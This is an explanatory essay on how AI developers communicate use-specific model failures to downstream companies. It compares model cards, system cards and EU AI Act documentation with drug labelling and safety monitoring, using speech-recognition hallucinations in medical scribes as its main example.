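# Telling downstream companies how an AI model fails in particular uses: what drug labelling, off-label prescribing and drug safety monitoring teach

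## How the limits of a drug and of an AI model reach the people who use them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many different tasks. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, usually supplies it to other companies, which build it into their own products, such as a note-taking tool for doctors. Many of these products do jobs that the developer never tested. In those jobs, the model can fail in ways that the developer's tests did not reveal, or revealed only in a setting where the failure did not seem to matter. People who work on AI governance disagree about how developers should tell these companies about such failures, and about how much developers can know about them.

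Medicine had this problem before AI did. A drug company tests a medicine for one condition, and doctors then prescribe it for others. Regulators control the drug's labelling and collect reports of harm once it is on sale, but they leave doctors free to depart from the labelling. Only some of this arrangement carries over to AI, and the differences are easiest to see by following one drug and one model from maker to patient.

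### One medicine, from trial to label and back

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must submit clinical data to the federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showing that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. "Safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, as the FDA explains in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. A use that the FDA has approved on such evidence is called an indication.

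Recombinant factor VIIa was approved to treat uncontrolled bleeding in people with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly. The evidence behind any approval comes from a limited group of patients. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants. These studies also tend to leave out younger and older patients, people with several illnesses and people who take other medicines. Rare harms can go unnoticed simply because there are too few participants.

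With approval comes the drug label. This is not the sticker on the bottle. It is a detailed document for health professionals, which the company writes and the FDA reviews, as the American Cancer Society explains in *Off-label Drug Use*, and it covers the approved uses, the dosing and the known risks. Only information that research supports and the FDA has approved may go into it. Other uses therefore stay out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a doctor who looks up such a use in the label will find no dosing for it, no warnings about interactions and no list of possible adverse events. (An adverse event is a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.)

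Doctors may still prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a condition, at a dose or to a patient group outside its approved label. This is lawful because the FDA regulates the drug and traditionally does not regulate the practice of medicine, although the company faces tight limits on promoting such uses. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, stresses that "off-label" means only that the drug has not been evaluated in that context. Prescribing against a contraindication is different, because a known danger rules the use out.

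Much off-label practice is sound. Doctors use tricyclic antidepressants as a first-line treatment for nerve pain, although the drugs are not approved for it, and ECRI cites an estimate that at least half of chemotherapy regimens involve off-label drugs. But wide acceptance does not prove that a use is safe. The FDA gives the example of atypical antipsychotics, which doctors commonly used for behaviour problems although the drugs were generally approved for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

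Hospitals used factor VIIa for its approved indication only 3% of the time, according to a study by Yank and colleagues that ECRI describes. The off-label uses included severe bleeding after injury and bleeding inside the skull. They found no evidence that the drug worked in these uses, for example by reducing deaths, and they found more adverse events, such as blood clots, in some of them. A trial in people with haemophilia could not have settled whether the drug worked or caused more adverse events in these other uses.

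Patients, caregivers, health professionals and manufacturers can all report harm from a drug, and regulators use these reports when they decide whether to change its label or take it off the market. This work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines in use is called pharmacovigilance. The US label for factor VIIa now carries a boxed warning about blood clots. Boxed warnings are the most prominent kind, and the FDA reserves them for serious risks.

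Even a boxed warning does not reach every doctor. In a 2009 study by Chen and colleagues, primary care doctors and psychiatrists correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a given use of a drug only 55% of the time. One unapproved use was the subject of a boxed warning, yet 41% believed the FDA had approved it.

### One model, from developer to patient

Whisper is an open-weight speech recognition model from OpenAI, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI also offers it through an API, which lets another company's software use the model on OpenAI's machines. At release, OpenAI hoped that developers would add voice interfaces to "a much wider set of applications". Whisper is narrower than the models behind chatbots, and it may fall outside the EU AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI model", which *Article 3* limits to models that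 can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". But its path into hospitals is unusually well documented, and a chatbot model would take the same path.

*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes that path for OpenAI's Whisper model. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on medical language and built a tool that transcribes and summarises consultations. In the EU AI Act's terms, Nabla is a downstream provider, a company that builds a model into its own product or system. The deployers, the organisations that use the finished system in their work, included the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool,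 and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

OpenAI's documents provide information at the first link, from developer to downstream provider. One is the model card, which states a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. In its card for *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, OpenAI recommends against use in "high-risk domains" and strongly urges users to evaluate the model in their own setting before they deploy it. Another is the acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids or restricts.

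These two documents applied to different ways of getting Whisper, according to an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Fox in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. The usage policies covered customers who used Whisper through the API, and prohibited certain high-stakes decision-making uses. Those who downloaded the model got the model card's recommendation instead of a ban.

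EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model (*Article 53*). *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence and technical means of integration.

None of these documents goes automatically to the hospital, let alone the patient. The deployer learns what the companies before it choose to pass on, and warnings can become weaker along the way. Microsoft's catalogue entry for another version of Whisper, *openai-whisper-large*, advises customers to use the model "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI advised against using it in those domains.

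The two chains differ most in how information about errors travels back from users. Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons", so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said. Nabla relied on clinicians to edit and approve each note. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that patients often notice the errors first in England, where 27 AI scribes (tools that listen to a consultation and write the note) are in use. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had nerve damage. The UK's medicines regulator has not classed these scribes as medical devices. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) notes that suppliers on NHS England's registry certify their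 own compliance with its standards. By contrast, a US drug label needs the regulator's approval.

A developer that discovers a fault after release may also struggle to find out whose models have inherited it. Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, searched for healthcare models built on one medical imaging model whose training data may have included illegal images. They found at least four, but the search took more than 60 hours because they had to read through papers and model cards that didn't record such links consistently.

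| Step | Recombinant factor VIIa | Whisper in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Trials for one indication | Tests of speech recognition and translation |
| Outside approval | FDA approves the drug and its label for that indication | No approval of the model for a particular use |
| Main documents | Drug label | Model card, acceptable use policy, developer documentation |
| Who chooses the use | Doctor | Downstream provider, then deployer |
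| How harm comes to light | Adverse event reports to the regulator | Clinicians' checks of the notes, patients' complaints |

The table leaves out a difference in what was tested. A doctor who prescribes factor VIIa for a head injury gives the patient the same substance that the trials tested, but Nabla had altered Whisper before any clinic used it, so OpenAI's test results described a somewhat different product. The word "off-label" also means less for an AI model, because the model has no approved label. It can only mean a use outside what the developer tested or stated.

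### The same error in two uses

Whisper sometimes produces words that nobody spoke, an error that engineers call hallucination. An earlier version of the model card, visible in an edit by Hugging Face employee ArthurZ, included "Thank you for listening. Please subscribe to the channel" as a common example. That is a minor error at the end of a subtitled video. In another recording, Whisper invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics". If that recording had been of a medical consultation, the next doctor to read the patient's file might have looked for a drug that does not exist, or wondered what infection the patient had.

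This is a use-specific failure mode, meaning one that appears, or matters, only in a particular task, population or workflow. The population can matter as much as the task. A hearing viewer may notice that a caption does not match the speech. But Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf and hard-of-hearing people have no way to identify the invented text.

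These errors can matter even when they are rare. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the Associated Press figures, found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or roughly 1.4%, and classed nearly 40% of the hallucinations as harmful or concerning. Schellmann co-wrote both the study and the news report, so the two are not independent. A maker of video subtitles might reasonably accept a 1.4% rate, but a hospital also needs to know what the invented words were.

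Some failures appear only in particular workflows. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations, recasting things the patient said as things the doctor had observed. A test of transcription accuracy would miss this error, because a scribe could transcribe every word correctly and still write a false note.

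Fox and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of any single failure rate. When they had the same AI model review the same candidate errors under two sets of instructions, it confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a failure rate unless the developer also explains what standard was used to count failures.

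### Tested, suspected and untested

What a developer can usefully pass on depends on what it knows, and OpenAI's card for Whisper mixes three different states of knowledge.

A tested limitation is a failure that the developer looked for and found. For example, OpenAI observed lower accuracy in languages for which it had less training data. A company planning a product in one of those languages can immediately choose another model or collect more data.

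A suspected limitation is one that the developer has reason to expect but has not measured. For example, OpenAI considers it "likely" that hallucinations are worse in those same languages. A downstream provider can use this to decide where to test first, but not to judge how bad the problem is.

When a developer says that a use of its model is untested, it is describing its own work, and readers can't infer that the use is dangerous or that it is probably fine. OpenAI writes that Whisper may be capable of speaker diarization (working out who spoke when), particularly after fine-tuning, but that it has not robustly evaluated this. An AI scribe that used Whisper to separate the doctor's words from the patient's would depend on that ability. Off-label use of a drug has a similar status for the regulator.

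The card's best-known sentence recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but OpenAI does not attach this advice to a finding. The card does not mention medical consultations. Nabla could not have known from that sentence alone whether OpenAI had tested Whisper on consultations and found that it failed, had reason to worry that it would, or had never looked.

### Four views on what to do

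Some people think developers should label their models much as drug companies label drugs, in a standard document that covers the tested uses, the known failures and the gaps. Others expect less from documents written before release and would collect reports of failures in use, then share the findings back along the supply chain. A third group would put the main effort into risk assessment by downstream providers and deployers, who know the task and the people affected and can work out what could go wrong in their own use of the model. The most restrictive view is that developers should use licences, contracts and access controls to keep their models out of uses where failure would be dangerous and nobody has shown that the model is suitable.

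## What developers now tell the companies that build on their models

All four views are responses to the same documents. Almost every popular AI model now comes with a model card, and the card for one of the most capable models is about 210 pages long. But a company that wants to know how a model is likely to fail in its own product will find little help in these documents.

### Cards for open-weight models

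Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the site's 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. They found that 498 had a model card, 425 stated a licence and 376 had fields about safety, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

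Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has published a usage policy, but Chae and colleagues left it out of that last figure because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the share, to about 40%. The stricter count is probably the better guide to what downstream providers learn, since a company that downloads a Qwen model and reads its card will not come across the policy.

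Chae and colleagues measured safety information by searching the cards for keywords based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Information security came up most often, with at least one keyword in the documentation of 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183).

These counts show only that a word appears, so a card in which the developer admits it never checked for bias counts the same as a card with a full set of results. Some of the keywords are also very broad. The lists for the top two categories both include "capabilities", so a card in which the developer merely praises a model's coding capabilities would count towards both. Many of those 256 cards may therefore contain nothing about weapons. The 75.2% figure appears to come from the same search, so the share of cards with useful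 safety information could be much lower.

Chae and colleagues report that the cards' safety sections frequently consist of general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content". Developers often leave out which failures they observed, how they tested and under what conditions the model's behaviour got worse. Chae and colleagues put no percentage on this. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" is similarly general. A company that makes AI scribes could design a test around a statement that the model invents words during long silences, but not around a general disclaimer.

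Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no link between popularity and fuller documentation, even though so many companies depend on the most popular ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords, and the identity of the developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety keywords, and cards for Qwen models fewer. The sample can't show whether these models are better documented than obscure ones, but wide use has evidently not pushed their developers towards a common standard. Drug companies don't have this freedom, because the FDA reviews the labels of rarely prescribed drugs as well as those of bestsellers.

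Downstream providers also struggle to learn where a model's behaviour comes from. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, or on another model's ratings of its answers, and Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in a standard way. A provider that hears of a failure in one model then can't tell whether a second model has learned the same behaviour from it. Wang and colleagues had to search at length for models built on one medical imaging model, even though at least some developers had written those links down.

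Acceptable use policies mostly address a different problem. Chae and colleagues compare the terms for five model families: Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five sets of terms restrict uses that harm people, break the law or deceive. A company building an AI scribe has no intention of doing any of these things, so the restrictions tell it nothing about whether its product will work. The terms for Qwen also cover high-risk uses, and those for Stable Diffusion cover medical and legal ones. In such fields, an honest company can do harm simply because the model makes a mistake. Even there, a restriction does not tell the company what the mistake would be. (Chae and colleagues would write these policies into licences to make them binding.)

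### How much the largest developers disclose

Many downstream providers pay to use a closed model through an API, and Chae and colleagues' sample doesn't include closed models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers both closed models and those that can be downloaded. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score major developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, from the data that went into the model to its effects once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41.

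Part of that fall comes from changes to the index itself. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this was the first edition with new indicators, and the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy. The index also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

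Some of the decline is real, however. Seven of the nine companies with scores in both years lost points, although harder indicators could account for some of that. Harder indicators can't explain why AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Which information is missing matters more to a downstream provider than the average. Wan and colleagues found that companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the model after release and with what effects. A hospital supplier would have good reason to want the information on use and effects, because another company may already have tried the same use and had problems.

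Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. This is a serious gap if failure rates generally depend as much on how failures are counted as they did in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may do well on a medical exam partly because it has seen the answers, and without that disclosure a provider cannot correct for this.

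The three highest scorers on the index, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers insist on more information, though the index can't show this. A high score also doesn't mean that a company says much about particular uses. Stanford CRFM notes that business-focused companies lead by an especially wide margin in disclosing the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power. These disclosures might help a customer with a copyright question, but they are only indirect evidence of how the model will fail.

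### Inside the newest system cards

The developers of the most capable models publish the longest documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Its table of contents roughly shows Anthropic's priorities.

| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks and cyberattacks | 45 |
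| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 49 |
| The model's own possible welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities, mostly benchmark results | 40 |

Healthcare takes up no more than two of the 40 pages on capabilities, with results on two benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. Another ten or so pages cover the life sciences and professional work, such as office and legal tasks. Several of the other benchmarks test software engineering. These results concern particular uses, but they mainly help a customer choose between models. A hospital supplier also needs to know what kinds of errors a model makes. It could not tell from even a very good score whether the model tends to turn a patient's remark into an examination finding, as two of the scribes in Fox and colleagues' study did.

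Some of Anthropic's findings would be useful to particular downstream providers, if those providers saw that the findings applied to them. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards will block some harmless requests, which matters to anyone building a tool for security engineers. It also reports that, on factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor to decline to answer, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A company planning a drug reference tool for pharmacists should worry about the extra wrong answers. But Anthropic reports the result for factual questions in general, so the company would have to work out for itself that it matters for its tool.

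It would also have to work quickly. Anthropic published this card on 1 September 2026 and announced the model's next version ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Factor VIIa doesn't change from year to year, so evidence about it accumulates, but a provider that moves to a new version of a model can't assume that the old test results still apply.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the newer card, where the main safety sections come in the same order. One passage he quotes shows how a use-specific warning can end up where few customers would look. As part of its work on biological risk, Anthropic had teams attempt difficult research tasks with the model's help. It concluded that the model was highly capable at supporting literature reviews, but that it cited papers of only shallow relevance and overestimated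 how novel small variations were. Anyone building a research assistant for biologists would want to know this, but it appears in the part of the card about biological threats.

OpenAI gives health a similarly small share of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the health section starts on page 17 and ends by page 19. The card then has more than 20 pages on alignment and nearly 30 on how well people can monitor the model, before the assessment of catastrophic risks begins on page 71. In the newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that assessment comes near the front and covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

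The Astra card includes some tests for particular groups and situations. OpenAI separately tested the model's responses to users under 18, ran simulated conversations about mental health, and measured hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October update for two other models, includes the same tests and adds another mental health benchmark. These tests all concern people who talk to the model directly. When an AI scribe writes a patient's notes, the patient doesn't talk to the model and may never know which one it is.

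Google's equivalent document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has the narrowest focus. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. In roughly the first 90 pages, no heading names an ordinary commercial use such as healthcare or law. As its title makes clear, Google did not write it as a guide for customers.

Developers have good reasons for this emphasis. A scribe company can test the quality of its own notes, but it is in no position to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. California law also requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as Chae and colleagues explain, and Anthropic lists that law among those its compliance framework covers. So system cards are long partly because they answer questions from regulators and safety researchers, which downstream providers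 rarely share.

### Documents that start from the use

Developers do publish some use-specific information elsewhere. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, Anthropic lists problems they may see, links each to a section of advice, and suggests they "start with the section that matches what you observe". The problems include the model ending its turn before the work is finished and a coding agent repeating existing code instead of merging it.

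This is close to what a downstream provider needs, because it connects a failure to a workflow and suggests a response. But these failures mostly inconvenience the customer, who will notice when a job is half done. The guide is not meant to cover errors that go unnoticed and hurt someone else. A drug label puts dosing instructions and warnings in one document, whereas Anthropic's customers have to combine information from a prompting guide, a system card and a usage policy.

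A developer finds it easier to write about uses when it has a particular field in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for the life sciences, with capability tests in medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, and applied research. It presents these tests before discussing catastrophic risks. The test areas are somewhat like a drug's indications, because OpenAI named the fields and tested the model in them, but no regulator has judged whether the results are good enough.

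Microsoft's transparency notes and Amazon's AI service cards also start from a product, such as speech transcription, and discuss its intended uses and limitations. That works well for a service that does one job. When the service is access to a general-purpose model, the possible uses are again open-ended, so the company has to give general advice instead.

### What EU law makes developers pass on

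Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to inform downstream providers. Developers can meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each entry show whether the information is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers the information marked for them without waiting to be asked, while the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it.

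| For downstream providers | For the authorities only |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, or restricted ones | Subject areas, regions and languages in the data |
| Types of system the model suits, or does not suit | Checks for bias in the training data |
| Earlier models that it modifies | How the developer trained the model, and why it did so that way |
| Type, source and curation of the data | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
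| Licence, acceptable use policy and technical requirements | Computing power and energy |

The first two entries in the right-hand column would help a provider that is considering an untested use. For example, a company planning a scribe for Welsh-speaking patients would want to know whether the developer had trained or tested the model on medical material, or on Welsh. The developer must record a general description of this, but the form does not require the developer to share it with the company.

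A developer can complete the entry for intended uses without naming any. It can describe the uses it intends (the form's examples include translation, scheduling and customer support) or list the uses it restricts or prohibits. If neither is compatible with the model's licence, it can enter "N/A". The recommended length is 200 words. For the entry on types of system, the developer can similarly list either those into which a company can integrate the model or those into which it should not. A developer could therefore complete both entries with prohibitions alone, and a provider whose product was on neither list would not know whether the developer had considered it.

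The form has no field for known failures or evaluation results. A developer must describe the test data and, if it has released its evaluation code, tell downstream providers how to get it, but it does not have to report how well the model performed.

Annex XII of the AI Act also has no item for limitations or test results, although it covers the model's architecture, licence, inputs and outputs, and the data used for training, testing and validation. It is stricter than the form on intended uses, because developers must list the tasks the model is intended to perform and cannot list prohibited uses instead. The form is more helpful on a model's origins, because a developer that has fine-tuned an existing general-purpose model must name the original. That entry would have shortened Wang and colleagues' search, though it would not reveal that a model was trained on another model's answers.

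Both lists therefore fall short of Article 53, which explicitly mentions limitations. A developer could complete every field in the form and leave a downstream provider with no understanding of how the model fails. It is doubtful that this would satisfy the law, because Annex XII sets only a minimum, and the code also lets downstream providers request further information. A small company that doesn't know what to ask for may still receive only the form.

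Chae and colleagues point out that even this duty generally does not apply to open-weight models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. In the researchers' sample, 61.4% of the models had permissive open-source licences, so the exemption could cover many of the models companies download most.

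The missing fields would not be hard to add. Chae and colleagues have drafted a safety card with a field for known failure modes, where developers should "be specific", and another for anything they did not test or tested too little. They also specify that the results apply only to the release tested, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again. If OpenAI had filled in such a card for Whisper, Nabla could have checked whether medical consultations appeared under known failures, under gaps in testing, or not at all.

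## The case for labelling AI models the way drugs are labelled

US regulation sets the headings of a drug label, their order and some of the sentences, so a drug company cannot choose which of a medicine's limits to mention. Supporters of labelling want something similar for AI and have argued for it mainly in healthcare, where the comparison with drugs is closest.

### The responsible use label

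*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) proposes a "responsible use" label for AI systems in healthcare. A blog post about the proposal (Eva, 2024) lists the label's eight parts: approved uses, unapproved uses, possible side effects, adverse reactions, warnings and precautions, use in particular groups of people, completed studies, and the "ingredients" of the algorithm, such as its training data.

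In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, Ghassemi says a label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because medical practice changes. A hospital would want to know, for instance, whether the training data covered the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors worked very differently. Place matters because models tend to perform worse in hospitals far from where the data was collected. The label's sections on ingredients and completed studies are meant to supply these facts.

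For a model that predicts one outcome, time and place may be enough for a sensible decision. A generative model can do many jobs, so its users also need to know about manner. Ghassemi gives the example of a model that reads patients' notes and proposes billing codes, the standard codes a hospital uses to charge for care. The developer has evaluated the model for that job and can disclose that it overbills for some conditions and under-recognises others. But a hospital could also use the same model to decide which patients see a specialist. The label's "unapproved usage" section covers uses like this, which the model can perform but the evidence doesn't support.

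Nsoesie and Ghassemi expect the label to change how developers and adopters, such as hospitals, behave. Developers who know they will have to disclose a model's limits should think about those limits earlier. Ghassemi, for example, would not want to admit that a model had learned only from male chatbot users' conversations, and so would have a reason to find more varied data. Writing down whom the data describe, when they were collected and which cases they omit can also alert a developer to problems. According to Nsoesie and Ghassemi, the label makes adopters consider how their use departs from the stated one and "forces them to take responsibility". A hospital that used the billing model for referrals would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned. Both effects are plausible, but Ghassemi argues for them without giving measurements.

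### Earlier labels for medical AI

The idea of labelling AI models for doctors is older than today's chatbots. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care, but someone later asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

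In 2015, Microsoft researchers described an earlier model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less treatment could have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

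Sendak and colleagues responded with Model Facts, a one-page label for the clinicians who act on a model's output. Their example label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It includes warnings against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. A doctor can act on each of these warnings more easily than on OpenAI's advice to keep Whisper out of "high-risk domains". Every hospital that adopts the model would also get a new label with results from its own patients. Sendak and colleagues wrote that the design needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately.

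Gerke (2023), a law professor, wants the FDA to set labelling standards for AI medical devices. In *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, she cites a review of 161 such devices on the US market. Only seven had public information about the race or ethnicity of the people in their data, and only 13 had public information about gender. A dermatologist could therefore use a skin cancer tool without knowing that its developer had trained it mostly on white skin.

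Gerke lists eleven types of information for a one-page label, including the model's type, its performance at each test site, its limitations and the alternatives to using it. Manufacturers would update the label whenever the algorithm changed and tell users about each update. The FDA required Apple to show that people could use its heart-monitoring app correctly from the labelling alone, and Gerke thinks it could ask the same of other manufacturers. She responds to the complaint that nobody reads labels by saying that people should at least have the choice to read them. *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2025) adds a simpler label for the front of the package, and the Illinois News Bureau reports that she now wants separate full labels for practitioners and consumers.

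The sepsis model and most of Gerke's examples each have a single use, while a foundation model has many. It is therefore unclear how much of a drug label a foundation model's developer could fill in.

### A drug label, section by section

A US drug label opens with about a page of highlights. The full text then begins with any boxed warning, followed by the 17 numbered sections listed in eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*. The order reflects clinical importance, according to the FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*. The table covers the parts most relevant to failures. Its last column is a judgement based on the kinds of cards developers now publish.

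| Part of the drug label | AI counterpart | Evidence needed | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Failures that could kill or seriously injure | Harm in use, or severe failures in tests | Sometimes, from tests |
| Indications | Tasks the developer vouches for | Controlled tests of the whole task | For a few tasks |
| Limitations of use | Popular uses that work badly | Knowledge of common uses, and tests of them | Partly, if it runs the model itself |
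| Contraindications | Uses to rule out | A demonstrated hazard | Rarely |
| Warnings and precautions | Serious failures and how to reduce them | Reasonable grounds to blame the model | Often |
| Adverse reactions | Failure rates for each task | Failures, total cases and a comparison | Mostly for benchmarks |
| Specific populations | Languages, ages, patient groups | Separate results for each group | For some groups |
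| Clinical studies | Studies of people working with the model | Trials in realistic conditions | Rarely |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a boxed warning on a drug label is ordinarily based on clinical data, but serious harm to animals can be enough when no clinical data exist. A developer's laboratory tests could similarly justify a warning about an AI model. If a model invented drug doses in simulated consultations, the developer would have grounds to say so at the top of the model card before any real patient was harmed.

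For most drugs, a company can list an indication only if well-controlled studies provide substantial evidence that the drug works for it. The company also may not imply other uses elsewhere in the label. Under an equivalent rule for AI models, a developer could not publish a medical benchmark score unless medicine was among the model's stated uses. It would have to show that the model did some medical job well, or remove the score. Customers would lose some information, just as doctors find little in a drug's label about off-label uses.

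A drug label states limitations of use in its indications section. If the evidence supports a drug only in some patients, the company must say so. The FDA may also require a statement that evidence of safety or effectiveness is lacking when doctors commonly use a drug for a condition, or widely believe that it helps, but most of the evidence is against that use. To write a similar statement, an AI developer would need to know how its customers use the model. A developer that offers its model through an API may learn some of this from the requests it handles, but it can't see those requests when companies run an open-weight model on their own machines.

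On a US drug label, contraindications must be "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities", and a company that knows of none must write "None". The European Commission gives similar advice in its guideline on the summary of product characteristics, the EU's counterpart to the US label. A lack of data alone should not lead to a contraindication, and groups left out of the trials should generally be covered under warnings. OpenAI's advice about high-risk domains would not qualify as a contraindication, because OpenAI did not tie it to a finding. OpenAI would have to name the hazard or present the advice as a precaution.

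The threshold for a warning is lower. A company must add one as soon as it has reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, even if it cannot yet prove the link. OpenAI's suspicion that Whisper hallucinates more in languages with little training data might belong here, if OpenAI could support it. Although labels generally leave out unapproved uses, the FDA may require a warning about one if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way and the use carries a significant risk.

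On a drug label, a company must normally give the rate of adverse reactions in trials beside the rate for a comparator, such as a placebo, and state how many people took the drug. Reactions discovered through reports after sale go in a separate list. For an AI scribe, the natural comparator is a note that a doctor wrote unaided, which may also contain mistakes. Developers publish many scores, but this comparison would require collecting consultations, agreeing on what counts as a failure and checking both sets of notes.

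The rules on specific populations may be the most useful to copy. For older patients, the standard wording distinguishes trials that included too few of them to tell whether they respond differently from trials that included enough and found no difference. If the company did find a difference, it must describe it. If it lacks the required evidence for children of any age, it must normally write, "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." An AI developer could write similar statements immediately, because it knows which groups it did not test. A company planning a scribe for Welsh-speaking patients would then know whether the developer had any evidence for that group.

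In the clinical studies section of a drug label, companies describe how the important studies worked, who took part and what happened. They must not include "an encyclopedic listing of all, or even most, studies". A 210-page system card might well break that rule, and could still lack a study of doctors using the model for a particular job, which is what a hospital most needs from this section. The downstream provider is better able to run that study because it has the finished product.

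### What "rare" means

European drug labels also standardise the words for how often a reaction occurs. The European Commission sets five bands:

| Term | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | At least 1 in 100, but under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000, but under 1 in 100 |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000, but under 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 |

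If the data do not allow an estimate, the company can write "not known". It may not write that a drug is "well tolerated" or that adverse reactions "are normally rare". It also may not base a frequency band on the number of reports that doctors and patients send in, because those reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, or how many had trouble and never reported it.

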